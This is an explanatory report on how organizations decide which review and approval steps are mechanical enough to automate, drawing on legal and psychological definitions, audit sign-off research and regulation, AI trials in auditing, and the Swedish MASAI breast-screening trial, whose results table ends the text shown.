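# How organizations decide which oversight steps are mechanical enough to automate

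## What makes a review step mechanical or a matter of judgment

Most organizations have review steps, points where someone examines or approves work before it goes on to the person who will use it. A partner signs an audit file, a second radiologist reads a mammogram, or an engineer approves a colleague's edit to a program. Because reviews take time, organizations sort them, openly or by habit. They treat a step as mechanical if rules or a machine cover it fully, and as a matter of judgment if a person has to weigh facts that no rule settles in advance. Reclassification means moving a step, or some of the items that pass through it, from one group to the other. AI systems that read documents and give reasons for their answers have made many more steps candidates for reclassification.

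A single review step can combine mechanical checks with judgment. Suppose a salesperson claims 180 euros for a dinner with two clients, and a manager has to sign the claim. A program can check whether a receipt is attached, whether the amounts match, whether the cost per head is under the limit, and whether somebody has already claimed the same receipt. It cannot determine from the form whether the clients came or whether there was still a deal to discuss. It can identify this as the fourth such dinner since March, but whether four is too many depends on what the clients are worth and what the manager knows about the salesperson. Company policy probably lists the signature as one step, although it covers both the checks and the judgments.

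Office jobs often seem to combine tasks that differ in how much of them a machine could do. In *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams*, Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues (2026) extracted 2.7 million tasks from UK Civil Service job advertisements and had eight AI models estimate how much of each task current AI could perform. Differences among tasks within a single role made up 65.3% of the variation, while profession and grade together explained 4.0%. These estimates describe technical potential rather than what any department has automated, but they suggest that asking whether a machine can do a whole job is usually too coarse, and the same applies to a whole approval.

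### Where the distinction comes from

Lawyers, psychologists and economists each drew a similar distinction between mechanical work and judgment for their own purposes, but they mean different things by it.

The oldest distinction between mechanical steps and judgment comes from law, where courts needed to know which acts they could order an official to perform. In *Mississippi v. Johnson* (1867), US Chief Justice Chase described a ministerial duty as one "in respect to which nothing is left to discretion". One of his examples was a statute that required the Postmaster General to credit a firm with whatever sum the Solicitor of the Treasury found due to it. Crediting the money was ministerial because the Solicitor had already used judgment to decide the amount. Many other steps look mechanical because someone has already made the judgment they depend on.

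California's environmental law requires environmental review for discretionary permits, unless some other exemption applies, but not for ministerial ones. Stanislaus County treated every ordinary well permit as ministerial. In *Protecting Our Water and Environmental etc. v. County of Stanislaus*, Justice Corrigan (2020), writing for the California Supreme Court, held that the county could not do so. One of the standards behind the permits required an "adequate" distance between a well and any source of contamination. It suggested figures, such as 50 feet from a sewer line and 150 from a cesspool, but let the county raise or lower them according to the site. The court did not declare all the permits discretionary, since many of them might involve only checking fixed requirements. The test was whether the official had authority to refuse or reshape the project, so even an intricate calculation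 is ministerial if the official has no choice about the result.

In psychology, "mechanical" describes a way of combining information. Paul Meehl framed the distinction in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared experts' predictions with those of formulas. Grove and Meehl later defined a clinical prediction as one reached through informal thought and discussion, and a mechanical prediction as one reached by any procedure that yields exactly reproducible results (*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, 1996). The procedure can be very crude. A 1928 Illinois study predicted how 3,000 parolees would fare by counting how many of 21 factors were favorable or unfavorable for each of them. Three prison psychiatrists did slightly better than the count at predicting success but much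 worse at predicting failure, and they left a sizable share of the cases undecided. The inputs can also include human opinion. One scale for predicting the results of electroshock therapy added up 30 ratings, some of them highly interpretive, and easily outperformed the psychiatric staff.

Grove and Meehl gathered 136 studies comparing predictions by human experts with those of a mechanical method, such as a formula. The mechanical method was clearly more accurate in 64 studies, the two were about equal in 64, and the experts were more accurate in 8, even though they had more information than the formula in most studies. This is strong evidence against assuming that a step needs a person because it feels like judgment, but it applies only partly to approvals. Each study had an outcome to check the predictions against, whereas nobody ever learns whether a client dinner was worthwhile. Grove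 and Meehl also left out some comparisons in which the experts could decline to predict. That was fair for measuring accuracy, but a large part of a reviewer's value to an organization is the option to say "I need to see more."

In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, the economists Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) called a task routine if machines could do it by following explicit programmed rules, and nonroutine if people did not understand the rules well enough to put them into code. Their examples of nonroutine tasks were driving through city traffic and reading scrawled handwriting on a check. Machines now do both because engineers trained them on examples instead of writing out the rules. The definition reflected what programmers could do at the time, and it has become dated as they have become able to do more. The paper's remark that a computer may take over the routine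 components of a mostly nonroutine job has held up better, and it applies to the expense claim.

A language model that approves expense claims fits none of these definitions neatly. The economists' definition requires explicit rules, which the model does not follow. The psychologists' definition requires reproducible results, but the model may decide the same claim differently on different days. The lawyers' definition depends on whether anyone has authorized the model to commit the company's money, regardless of how accurate it is.

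All three traditions have difficulty with steps that are predictable nearly all the time but still need judgment. Meehl's 1954 example was a formula that predicts a professor's cinema visits very well, until the week the professor breaks a leg. No designer would have included leg fractures in the formula, yet anyone who hears of the accident knows to overrule it. In an organization, such exceptions are not labeled when they arrive. People who overrule formulas freely also see exceptions where there are none, which is one plausible reason the experts did so badly in the comparisons.

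### The tests organizations use

The most natural test is whether anyone can write the rule down. If a finance department can state the conditions under which it always pays, a program can check them. But a written rule can still require judgment. Stanislaus County's printed well standard gave distances in feet but depended on the word "adequate", and company policies are full of similar words, such as "reasonable", "material" and "appropriate". The test can also miss mechanical steps, because reviewers may be following a rule they cannot state. Asking an AI model to sort the tasks does not solve these problems. Yin and colleagues (2026), cited by Ledingham and colleagues, gave three leading models the same scoring rubric and got average scores that differed by a factor of 3.6.

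Another test is how often reviewers agree with one another or approve what they review, but a high approval rate can have several explanations. If managers approve 99% of expense claims, the review may well be unnecessary. It is also possible that managers are signing without reading, which is a nominal review, or that employees are leaving doubtful expenses off their claims because they know a manager will read them. These situations call for different remedies. To tell them apart, a company needs a more intrusive check, such as submitting claims it knows to be improper or having a second person review a sample without seeing the first decision. Agreement rates can also mislead when improper claims are rare. If 1% of claims are improper, a rule that approves everything will agree with a perfect reviewer 99% of the time but catch none of the improper claims.

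Another test is how much harm a mistake would do and whether anyone could undo it. A company can recover 180 euros from next month's salary, but it may never recover money sent to a fraudulent supplier. This is probably the best test, but it depends on somebody noticing the mistake. Canale (2026) observes in *The Last Human Gate* that an undetected harmful error may take up no repair hours, so it appears to cost nothing in a ledger. Organizations also tend to estimate harm per item. A manager who misjudges one dinner loses the price of that dinner, while a program that misreads the limit per head repeats the mistake on every claim until someone looks.

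Track record sounds like the most scientific of the tests. The organization runs an automated reviewer in shadow mode, that is, beside the human reviewers and without letting it decide, and counts the mistakes it would have made. If it made none, a short calculation shows how much that proves. Let *p* be the true failure rate and suppose the trials are independent. The chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

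(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* · ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 250 clean trials, the bound is 3/250, or 1.2%. A company that handles 20,000 claims a year could complete a pilot of 250 without an error and still approve as many as 240 bad claims annually. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes 3,000 clean trials, and lowering it to one failure in 100,000 takes 300,000. A clean record of ordinary length is therefore little evidence that a step is safe from rare and expensive failures.

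Even 3/*n* is optimistic, because it assumes that someone would have spotted each failure, that the trials are independent, and that future claims will resemble past ones. If 250 claims come from one sales team in one month, all on the same template, they amount to far fewer than 250 independent trials. Future claims may also differ, since employees who learn that no person reads claims under 50 euros may start to submit more of them at 49. Pilots often begin with the easy items, which produces a selection effect, a difference in outcomes caused by which items were chosen rather than how they were reviewed. For this reason, Grove and Meehl excluded studies in which experts and formulas had judged different sets of people. An organization can seldom avoid this problem when it compares its automated approvals with its human ones, because it deliberately sent the hard cases to people.

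### What a review does besides catching errors

These tests all treat a review step as a filter for mistakes, but review also serves other purposes. It assigns responsibility, so once the manager has signed, an auditor knows whom to ask about the dinner. People also prepare a claim more carefully when they expect someone to read it. Review spreads knowledge too. A manager who reads claims learns which clients the team is meeting, and an engineer who reads a colleague's code change (a proposed edit to software) learns about a part of the system that only the colleague knew. Finally, review keeps skills in use. In her widely cited 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, Lisanne Bainbridge argues that automation takes over the ordinary cases and leaves people the difficult ones, for which they now get less practice.

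Deterrence, practice and accountability rarely appear in the figures an organization uses to decide whether to automate a review step, because the log records only errors caught and hours spent. That is some reason to distrust a decision based on the log alone, but not a reason to keep every signature. A manager who signs forty claims on a Friday afternoon without reading them learns nothing from them and doesn't deter anyone who knows they go unread. Random audits can also deter, training exercises can maintain skills, and a policy can name the person accountable for a class of payments. Someone who wants to automate the step can fairly argue that the company should get these benefits separately for less money, provided it then does so.

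Automation can also replace old review steps with new ones. Ledingham and colleagues asked an AI model to redesign 10,000 civil service roles. In the redesigned roles, administration fell from 30.0% to 24.6% of working time, while checking and assurance rose from 8.7% to 14.5%, mostly because the model replaced tasks with reviewing AI output. No department has carried out these redesigns. If something like them happened, many people would be checking work they no longer do themselves, and it is unclear how long they would stay good at it.

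### Three proposals from 2026

*When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026), from the AI lab of the Spanish bank Santander, is the most elaborate of several recent attempts to turn these considerations into a procedure. It proposes five gates that a role must pass in order. Automation must first bring a net benefit of at least 15%. The role then gets a score between 0 and 1 for each of four risks: losing unwritten knowledge, losing the ability to cope when systems fail, exposure to regulators who may demand human oversight, and loss of trust. A score of 0.70 or more on either of the first two keeps the role human. If the regulatory score is too high, AI does the work under human supervision, and if the trust score is too high, a person decides with AI assistance. A role that clears every gate must also have a weighted average score below 0.60, a limit meant to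 catch roles that are moderately risky on every count.

The worked examples show that a step can be easy to write down but unsafe to automate. Invoice entry scores 0.00 on unwritten knowledge and 0.10 overall, so the protocol automates it. Senior architecture review, in which experienced engineers approve major design decisions, scores 0.80 on unwritten knowledge and stays with people. Incident triage, which means deciding what to do first when production systems break, scores only 0.08 on unwritten knowledge, so a test based on that score alone would automate it. It stays with people because it has no manual fallback, can tolerate only one hour of downtime and has five other automated systems depending on it.

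Rodríguez Arias and colleagues also try to measure how individually harmless decisions add up. They compute the share of a process's working time spent in automated subtasks and raise a warning at 80%. In their example, a bank automates all five stages of granting a loan, each of which passed the gates by itself, so the share is 100%. But the warning disappears if regulation requires a person at any one stage. That exception seems too lenient, since a nominal review would satisfy it as well as a real one. One scoring rule also appears to be reversed. It assigns a lower resilience risk to a role that detects novel threats today than to one that does not, which makes the more vigilant reviewer easier to replace.

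The protocol has had little testing so far. Its examples are stylized profiles, and its weights and thresholds come from discussion inside the lab. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues have begun to compare the protocol with past automation decisions but have no results yet. They also have not measured whether two analysts would fill in the form the same way. They acknowledge that an institution could adjust the settings to get approval for what it already wanted to do to save money.

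Canale argues for replacing human reviewers in corporate governance, which here means the security, legal, purchasing and similar reviews that a project passes before a company buys or builds software. Canale reasons that the company needs the decision but not necessarily the person who now makes it, because a job title only records how the company currently divides its tasks. Canale sets three conditions for handing over a review. The replacement must have access to the information the policy calls for, its output must meet the required standard across the whole range of cases, and someone must have given it authority to act. For the company to claim that it saves labor, total human hours must also fall after counting exceptions, checking, corrections and upkeep.

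The information condition is the simplest and perhaps the most useful. Canale built two versions of a project. The text of its 26 Word documents was the same in both, and only a supplier's due-diligence status differed. That status was stored in a separate data file, and it changed the correct decision from approval to rework. No person or machine that reads only the Word documents can get both decisions right. A step like this can seem to need judgment when the reviewer needs the data file instead.

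The labor condition explains why automating most cases may save little work. Suppose people still handle 20% of the cases, and these take twice the average time. Those cases account for 40% of the original hours. If they also take 50% longer than before, say because the specialist has to reconstruct what the software did, they account for 60%.

Canale generated 300 fictional projects, each with five or six reviews, and gave them to three AI models to test whether software can do the reviews. A review counted as a success only if it had the right decision, findings, required actions, evidence and authorization.

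| Reviewer | Single reviews fully correct | Projects with every review correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.98% | 76.92% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 83.29% | 42.33% |
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 74.18% | 24.67% |
| Conventional program | 100% | 100% |

The gap between the columns matters to anyone who automates a chain of approvals based on success rates for single steps. Most of the failures were less serious than they look. Gemini reached the right decision in every review that Canale could score and lost points only on how it quoted its evidence. The other two models each made one wrongful approval. The models received the policies as executable rules and the facts as structured data. An ordinary program given the same inputs made no mistakes (last row), so the reviews were already mechanical in the sense the economists used in 2003. Because the same software wrote the policies and the answer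 key, the experiment measures how well the models follow stated rules. It did not test whether they could extract the facts from messy documents, where they should have an advantage over a conventional program.

*Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) covers only actions that nobody can cleanly undo, such as publishing an article or merging a code change into a protected codebase. In its design, a separate program holds the credential for the action and acts only if it finds a record that ties an approval to the exact item, the evidence and the version of the policy in force. A rule may replace the human approval if its owners declare in advance which items it covers, what it checks, which kinds of failure it does not check, and how to reverse it. Past agreement between the rule and human reviewers is not enough. A rule that merges documentation edits without review,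 for example, would exclude anything that touches passwords, encryption or deployment scripts. For the expense claim, the finance department would have to write down that its automatic approval of small dinners does not check whether any client was there.

Of the three proposals, only the one by Bindschaedler and colleagues draws on decisions by real reviewers. They replayed 271,035 records from code review, translation and writing assistance to see what would have happened if past decisions or simple rules had replaced some of the reviews. In code review, the automated decisions replaced 8.5% of reviews and differed from the human decision in about 1% of those. In translation, one rule let short passages through without review if they came from low-risk subjects and passed checks of terminology and structure. Human reviewers had made a different decision on roughly 63% of the passages it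 would have let through. The researchers could identify the reason for only 13.8% of the disagreements they examined. In those cases, reviewers had mostly smoothed clumsy sentences or changed the word order, neither of which the rule checked. A disagreement is not necessarily an error, since an editor may polish a sentence that was already acceptable. Nobody has yet run the design in a live approval process, and its records would show that a valid approval covered an action, but not whether the approval was right.

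## Financial audits: sign-offs, time budgets and automated testing

An approval record can be complete and valid even if nobody examined the work. Auditors have long dealt with this problem, because they both check other companies' approval processes and sign off on each step of their own work.

To plan an audit of a company's accounts, the team learns how the business makes money, decides how large an error would have to be to matter to investors, and assesses where errors or fraud are most likely. Junior staff then test samples of transactions, for instance by tracing an invoice to a delivery note and a payment. They also test the company's controls, which are its own checks to prevent or catch errors. Whoever does each step initials it. Seniors review the juniors' files, managers and partners review the seniors' work, and a partner signs the opinion. Auditing standards require professional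 judgment throughout, but it matters most in assessing risk, deciding how much evidence is enough, evaluating management's estimates and forming the opinion. Auditors need little judgment to match an invoice to a payment, but they may need a lot to decide what an unmatched invoice means.

### Signing for work that nobody did

Premature sign-off means signing for an audit step before completing the procedures it requires. It resembles a nominal review, except that the person signing was supposed to do the work, not just check it. Surveys have repeatedly found the practice since the 1970s, including one by Alderman and Deitrick in 1982. Raghunathan (1991), in *Premature Signing-Off of Audit Procedures*, questioned staff of the Big Eight accounting firms that then dominated the profession, and concluded that premature sign-off was not uncommon but did not appear to be frequent. The main reasons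 staff gave were that the step seemed inessential and that they were short of time.

An auditor who skips a step that seems inessential, but records it as completed, has in effect reclassified it as optional without telling anyone. The auditor may be right that the step is inessential, but the senior relies on evidence that does not exist, and the firm never learns that its staff consider the step useless.

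The shortage of time comes largely from budgets. A firm allots hours to each part of an audit, and the fee limits how many it can afford. For *The Operation of Control-Systems in Large Audit Firms* (1996), Otley and Pierce sent a postal survey to every audit senior in three of the then Big Six firms in Ireland. A later table by Arnold, Bernardi and colleagues lists 260 seniors for this research. The seniors reported premature sign-off, other shortcuts that lowered quality, and under-reporting of the hours they worked. In *Auditor time budget pressure* (1996), Otley and Pierce found that such behavior became sharply more frequent as auditors came to see their budgets as nearly unattainable. If so, a 10% cut may do little harm when a budget is comfortable but a great deal when it is already tight.

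Researchers elsewhere also linked shortcuts to tight budgets, and linked those budgets to fee pressure. In *A survey of time budget pressure and irregular auditing practices*, Willett and Page surveyed people who had just passed the final exams to become chartered accountants in England and Wales. According to Arnold and colleagues, the reasons given for shortcuts included budget pressure (60.5%), unimportant work (41.1%) and boring work (30.3%). These percentages may be shares of reasons or of respondents. In New Zealand, Cook and Kelley traced tight budgets mainly to fee pressure (50.4%) and poor planning (26.8%).

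 The English figures add up to more than 100% because respondents could give several reasons.

For *The Impact of Time Budget and Time Deadline Pressures on Audit Behaviour* (2021), Nehme, Michael and Haslam surveyed auditors at all levels of the UK's Big Four firms about premature sign-off and under-reporting. They treated pressure from limited hours separately from pressure from a fixed date. The difference matters for automation because software that saves 200 hours eases the budget but helps less with the deadline if the client delivers its data a week before publishing its results.

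All these surveys rely on auditors to report their own misconduct, so they probably miss some of it. Auditors who feel rushed may also be more willing to admit shortcuts, which would exaggerate the link between tight budgets and misconduct. Some research has found that tight budgets increase under-reporting of hours but have little effect on premature sign-off. Under-reporting would still be harmful, because a firm that plans next year's audit from this year's recorded hours will set another unrealistic budget.

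### What a signature on a review proves

The same question arises when auditors test a client's controls, many of which consist of a manager reviewing and signing something. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made such tests a legal requirement for large US public companies. It also created an audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), whose Auditing Standard No. 2 (2004) required auditors to give one opinion on the company's controls and another on management's assessment of them. Auditors had to gather most of the important evidence themselves, and do so again each year. The association Financial Executives International surveyed 217 companies in 2005 and put the average cost of first-year compliance at $4.36 million.

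In 2007 the PCAOB replaced the standard with Auditing Standard No. 5. Auditors now had to start from the accounts where a serious error was most likely and focus their testing on the controls that guarded against it. They no longer gave a separate opinion on management's assessment, and they could rely more on work by others, such as the company's internal auditors, and on what they had learned in earlier years. Under pressure to reduce costs, the regulator cut routine testing by letting auditors judge how much each company needed.

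Inspectors later found that many auditors had tested too little. According to The Accountant, a PCAOB report of December 2012 covered 309 audits and found that in 15% of them the firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion on the company's controls. Later inspections found similarly high rates. The PCAOB selects many audits for inspection because they look risky, so the rate for all audits may have been lower. The inspectors were describing firms that had not complied with the 2007 standard, as the CFA Institute (2014) explains, so these figures don't show that the standard caused the failures.

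In October 2013 the PCAOB staff addressed these failures, including weak testing of management's reviews, in Practice Alert No. 11. The staff warned auditors that a signature on a review is by itself little or no evidence that the review worked. An auditor also has to find out what the reviewer was looking for, how large a discrepancy had to be before the reviewer asked about it, how the company resolved the discrepancies, and whether the reviewer's information was reliable.

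Suppose a finance director compares each region's monthly sales with the budget, asks about any gap over $5 million, and signs the report. If a $2 million error would matter to investors, the director could read every report carefully and still miss a $3 million overstatement, because the threshold is too high. An auditor who checked only for the twelve monthly signatures would report that the control had worked all year.

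### Testing every transaction

Audit software can now test all of a company's transactions instead of a sample. Suppose a company records two million sales in a year, ten of which are fictitious. An auditor who checks 60 sales at random has about a 0.03% chance of picking at least one of the ten. In practice, auditors improve their odds by looking for large or unusual items, but they still leave most transactions unchecked. In a few hours, a program can compare every sale with its order, delivery note and payment.

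This removes the risk of drawing an unlucky sample, but the records will still match if whoever invented a sale also entered a false order and delivery note. A liability that the company never recorded will not be in the data. Someone also has to explain the exceptions the program flags. If it flags 1% of two million sales and each takes ten minutes to explain, the team will need more than 3,000 hours. Under a tight budget, the team may be tempted to raise the threshold until the list is short enough, or to clear exceptions in bulk.

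The PCAOB addressed some of these problems in June 2024 by amending its standards on technology-assisted analysis. The amendments set out what auditors should consider when they investigate items that a tool has flagged. An auditor who uses the same analysis both to assess risk and as evidence about an account must design it to serve both purposes. According to a summary in the Federal Register, the amendments also emphasize controls over information technology and the use of data detailed enough for the test. Monthly sales totals, for example, can hide a burst of invoices on the last day of the year.

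The PCAOB adopted these amendments to reduce the risk that auditors relying on such tools would issue opinions without enough evidence. Supporters also thought the amendments would encourage auditors to use the tools. In *Statement in Support of Technology-Assisted Analysis Amendments*, an official of the SEC, the US securities regulator, hoped they would help the profession keep young people who might otherwise be "bogged down in unnecessarily time-consuming processes".

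The most disputed paragraph of the amendments concerns electronic information that a company receives from outside and passes on to its auditor. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents US audit firms, raised its concerns in its *Comment Letter to the SEC re Technology-Assisted Analysis Amendments* (2024), and the PCAOB later issued a policy statement on how to apply the paragraph. The amendments cover financial years that began on or after December 15, 2025, so auditors of calendar-year companies will first apply them in full to the 2026 accounts. Inspectors have not yet been able to see how well the amendments work.

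### Whether firms measure the effect on quality

In 2024, the UK regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), asked the six largest audit firms how they approve and monitor automated tools. It published the answers in its *Thematic Review* (2025). Before releasing a tool, all six firms tested whether it worked as intended, for instance by comparing its output with the expected result. They often ran pilots, sometimes on lower-risk audits, and specialists in audit method usually had to approve the tool.

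Firms did much less after releasing the tools. None formally measured how the tools affected audit quality. They mostly tracked the more popular tools, mainly to learn how many teams were using them, typically for licensing. One firm reported usage against targets. A usage target can show whether staff have adopted a tool, but it also rewards teams for running the tool whether or not it improves the audit.

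The approval process had gaps too. Only two firms recorded a tool's limitations on the approval form, although others explained them in training material. Most applied the same process to every tool regardless of risk, and some exempted tools that only a few teams used. Firms usually reapproved a tool after changing it, but they relied on the tool's owner to notice when a change required it. Only one firm required reapproval at least every three years. These answers date from 2024, when the firms used generative AI mainly for chatbots and similar aids. The regulator later said firms had begun to modernize their oversight, according to an article reposted by CAalley, a website for Indian accountants.

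The effect would be hard to measure, because nobody knows how many errors remain in accounts that have passed an audit, and most accounts contain no serious error for a better method to find. Inspection results are the nearest thing to an independent measure. In 2026 the FRC judged that 79% of the 116 audits it inspected needed no more than limited improvements, the same share as the year before. CPIA's *Audit quality remains strong in 2026* (2026) notes some weaknesses in areas that depend heavily on judgment. Firms were adopting more tools over this period, so a large improvement might have shown up in the results, but differences in which audits the inspectors chose could easily have hidden a smaller one.

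### AI agents

In March 2026 the FRC published *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance*, which it called the first guidance on these technologies from any audit regulator. Agentic systems pursue a goal through several steps, with some autonomy in how they reach it. The guidance leaves firms to decide how much human review an output needs, rather than listing which steps need a person. Firms are to base that decision on how the tool performed in testing, how well staff know how to use it, and what would happen if an error got through. Review may be lighter if a tool produces consistently good results and trained staff use it as intended. It may need to be more extensive if auditors write their own instructions to the tool, because central testing cannot cover everything they might ask.

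The FRC also accepts that a tool that makes more errors than an auditor can sometimes produce a better audit. Suppose an AI system reads all 4,000 of a company's contracts and misjudges 2% of them, while a careful auditor would read 50 and misjudge none. The system may still find more of the contracts that matter. But the regulator warns that testing every item may be less conclusive about each one than traditional testing, and that firms must not overstate the results. In its example, a tool searches contracts for leases, and an auditor might mistake the output for a full summary and fail to look for other obligations in them.

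The guidance repeatedly mentions automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. One remedy is for reviewers to form their own view, for instance by listing the main risks in the accounts, before comparing it with the tool's. This takes up part of the time the tool saves. The FRC also acknowledges that firms could lose human expertise as they automate, but it leaves that risk out of the guidance, which covers only the quality of audits that use the tools.

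KPMG's Project Exponential, a trial on a medium-sized London-listed company in the FTSE 250 index, went further than earlier uses of AI. Umesh (2026) reported in November, in *KPMG trials AI agents to audit UK-listed FTSE 250 company*, that more than 100 agents worked through every phase of the audit, gathering and analyzing data, documenting their work and drafting findings. They ran in shadow mode alongside the conventional audit, and KPMG did not use their work to sign off the accounts. Staff gave the agents their objectives, supplied information from earlier audits and checked the results. In one case an auditor had to step in because an agent failed to match regulations with the company's documents.

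Cath Burnet, KPMG's UK head of audit, said that the AI agents' work agreed with the normal audit "in most cases" and that they sometimes went deeper and asked better questions. Burnet compared sampling to dipping a fishing net into a river, and testing all the data to stretching a net across it (Ingham, 2026, *KPMG says AI auditors nearly as good as humans*). But Burnet also said, "I don't think AI will ever run an audit," and the trial strengthened Burnet's view that people must apply their knowledge of the business and reach the conclusion.

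The trial is encouraging, but agreement with the human team is a limited test. "In most cases" does not specify how often the two differed or which was right. The two would also agree if both missed the same error. KPMG plans to extend the trial to as many as 20 larger audits. By the calculation in the previous section, even 20 audits without a serious miss would be consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 14%, although KPMG can learn more from the many separate tests within each audit. The companies in the trial may also be unusually easy to audit this way. Daily Pioneer's *KPMG runs first end-to-end AI audit of UK-listed firm* reports that Burnet told the *Financial Times* that few companies have clean enough data for AI on a large scale.

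Other large firms describe similar plans. PwC has also tested AI on the full audit process in parallel with its human teams. The firm has been increasing its use of AI while trying to keep the technology under control (Cohn, 2026, *PwC puts guardrails on AI in audit with human oversight*). EY says that AI makes its audits more thorough, and it is turning auditors into AI developers (Cohn, 2026, *EY leverages AI for audit*). Mark Babington of the FRC has said that auditors remain accountable for explaining and verifying what the machines produce. The FRC also sees a threat to auditors' independence if firms use insights from the AI to advise the companies they audit.

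### Who gets the savings

Audit firms mostly defend AI as a way to improve quality, but clients have noticed that it may also cut costs. As a client, KPMG's international umbrella organization told its auditor, Grant Thornton UK, to pass on savings from AI and threatened to find another auditor if it did not, according to people familiar with the talks quoted in The Irish Times' *KPMG pressed its auditor to pass on AI cost savings* (2026). KPMG also argued that its books were fairly simple and that Grant Thornton already knew them well. The fee fell 14%, from $416,000 for 2024 to $357,000 for 2025.

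Grant Thornton replied that good audits rely heavily on expert judgment and that its fees reflect the cost of both people and technology. KPMG pointed out that AI systems are expensive to develop and run, and said their greatest effect on auditing would probably be to improve its quality. When the *Financial Times* asked about Project Exponential, KPMG declined to say whether AI would reduce its clients' fees.

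There is little sign so far that audit fees are falling generally. A European survey published in November 2025 found that average audit fees had risen in every country but one. Hood (2026), in *Audit*, also reported higher fees and fewer clients in August 2026. *Consultants head for a showdown with their own clients* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that companies are also demanding savings from the Big Four and the consulting firm Accenture, though mainly on consulting. The KPMG negotiation is therefore an early example of production pressure (pressure to raise output or cut cost and delay), but it is not yet evidence of a trend.

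### Does automation make audits better?

There is a good case for automating routine audit tests. Software can test every transaction, and it doesn't skip tests out of boredom or tiredness. It can also keep a better record. KPMG's system logs each interaction with a timestamp, so a reviewer can see whether a test ran, whereas a junior's initials don't prove that the test was done. If machines do the routine work, auditors should have more time for estimates, unusual transactions and difficult conversations with management. The surveys of premature sign-off support this argument, since many of the shortcuts involved work that auditors found dull or pointless.

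The case for automation is strongest for tests that compare one record with another. Automating these tests directly addresses skipped work and small samples, and a firm can check the software against cases with known answers. The claim that auditors will spend the time they save on harder questions is weaker, because the firm could instead take on more clients or lower its fees. Otley and Pierce found that clients' expectations about fees influenced whether auditors thought their budgets attainable. If a firm cuts a budget by 300 hours because it expects a tool to save that many, and the tool saves only 200, its auditors will be under more pressure than before.

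Automation may also move premature sign-off to a different step. An auditor who once signed for 40 invoice tests may now sign that they reviewed 40 AI-drafted workpapers. The log shows that the software ran, but not that the auditor read its output. Auditors could be more tempted to sign without reading when the drafts are well written and usually right. Practice Alert No. 11 applies here too, because a signature from the "human in the loop" is weak evidence unless the firm knows what that person checked and which errors the check could have caught.

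A firm could test this by planting errors of known size in copies of real client data, giving the data to teams with and without the AI system under normal time budgets, and counting how many errors reach the final file. It should put some of the errors in the AI's drafts to see whether reviewers catch them. The trial would cost much more than counting licenses, but it would measure the combined effect of software, reviewers and deadlines on the audits clients get.

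## Breast screening in Sweden: replacing the second radiologist after a trial

Audit firms rarely learn how many errors their reviewers missed. Breast screening programs learn more about theirs, because many of the cancers that radiologists miss cause symptoms within a few years, and cancer registries record them. Researchers in Sweden used these records in a randomized trial of more than 100,000 women to test what happens when AI takes over part of the review.

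### Why two radiologists read each mammogram

A mammogram is an X-ray of the breast. Screening programs invite healthy women to have one about every two years, and radiologists find cancer in about five of every 1,000. Radiologists may look at hundreds of images a week, most of them with no sign of cancer, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*.

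European programs therefore use double reading, in which two radiologists examine every mammogram so that the second can catch cancers the first overlooks. In principle the two work independently, but practice varies. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* explains that at Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm, the second reader can see the first reader's decision. If either reader flags a mammogram, two radiologists discuss it and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests.

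Germany's program also uses double reading, yet it detected only about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016 (*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*). Double reading also requires twice as many readings, and many countries are short of breast radiologists. The production pressure here comes more from a lack of staff than from fees.

### How the trial worked

The trial is called MASAI, for Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence, and Kristina Lång of Lund University led it. Between April 2021 and December 2022, 106,106 women came for screening at four sites in southwest Sweden. Only 172 declined to take part. The researchers randomly assigned the other 105,934 either to standard double reading or to a procedure that used Transpara, a commercial AI system. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*,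 describe the AI procedure:

1. The software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two radiologists read those with a score of 10.
3. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious spots on the image, but the radiologists had instructions to look without the marks first and turn them on at the end.
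4. The radiologists decided whether to recall the woman, and could first take a difficult case to a consensus meeting. They had instructions to recall the riskiest 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

A score of 10 was the risk threshold, the score below which an item may skip a human review, in this case the second one. The scale was designed to put about a tenth of examinations at each score, but only 7.2% got a 10, so slightly fewer women than planned had two readers. The software never cleared a mammogram by itself. Radiologists also overruled it often, recalling only 38.9% of the women in its highest-risk group. When the software failed, as it did for 342 women, the program used standard reading.

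The procedure removed the second reader for most women and gave the remaining reader help from AI. The trial therefore tested both changes together, and its results don't show how much the second reader had been contributing.

### Fewer readings and more cancers found

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the main outcome in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. An interval cancer is a breast cancer that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Readers missed some that were visible on the mammogram, while others grew afterwards. The table combines these results with the earlier ones from Hernström and colleagues.

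| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analyzed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

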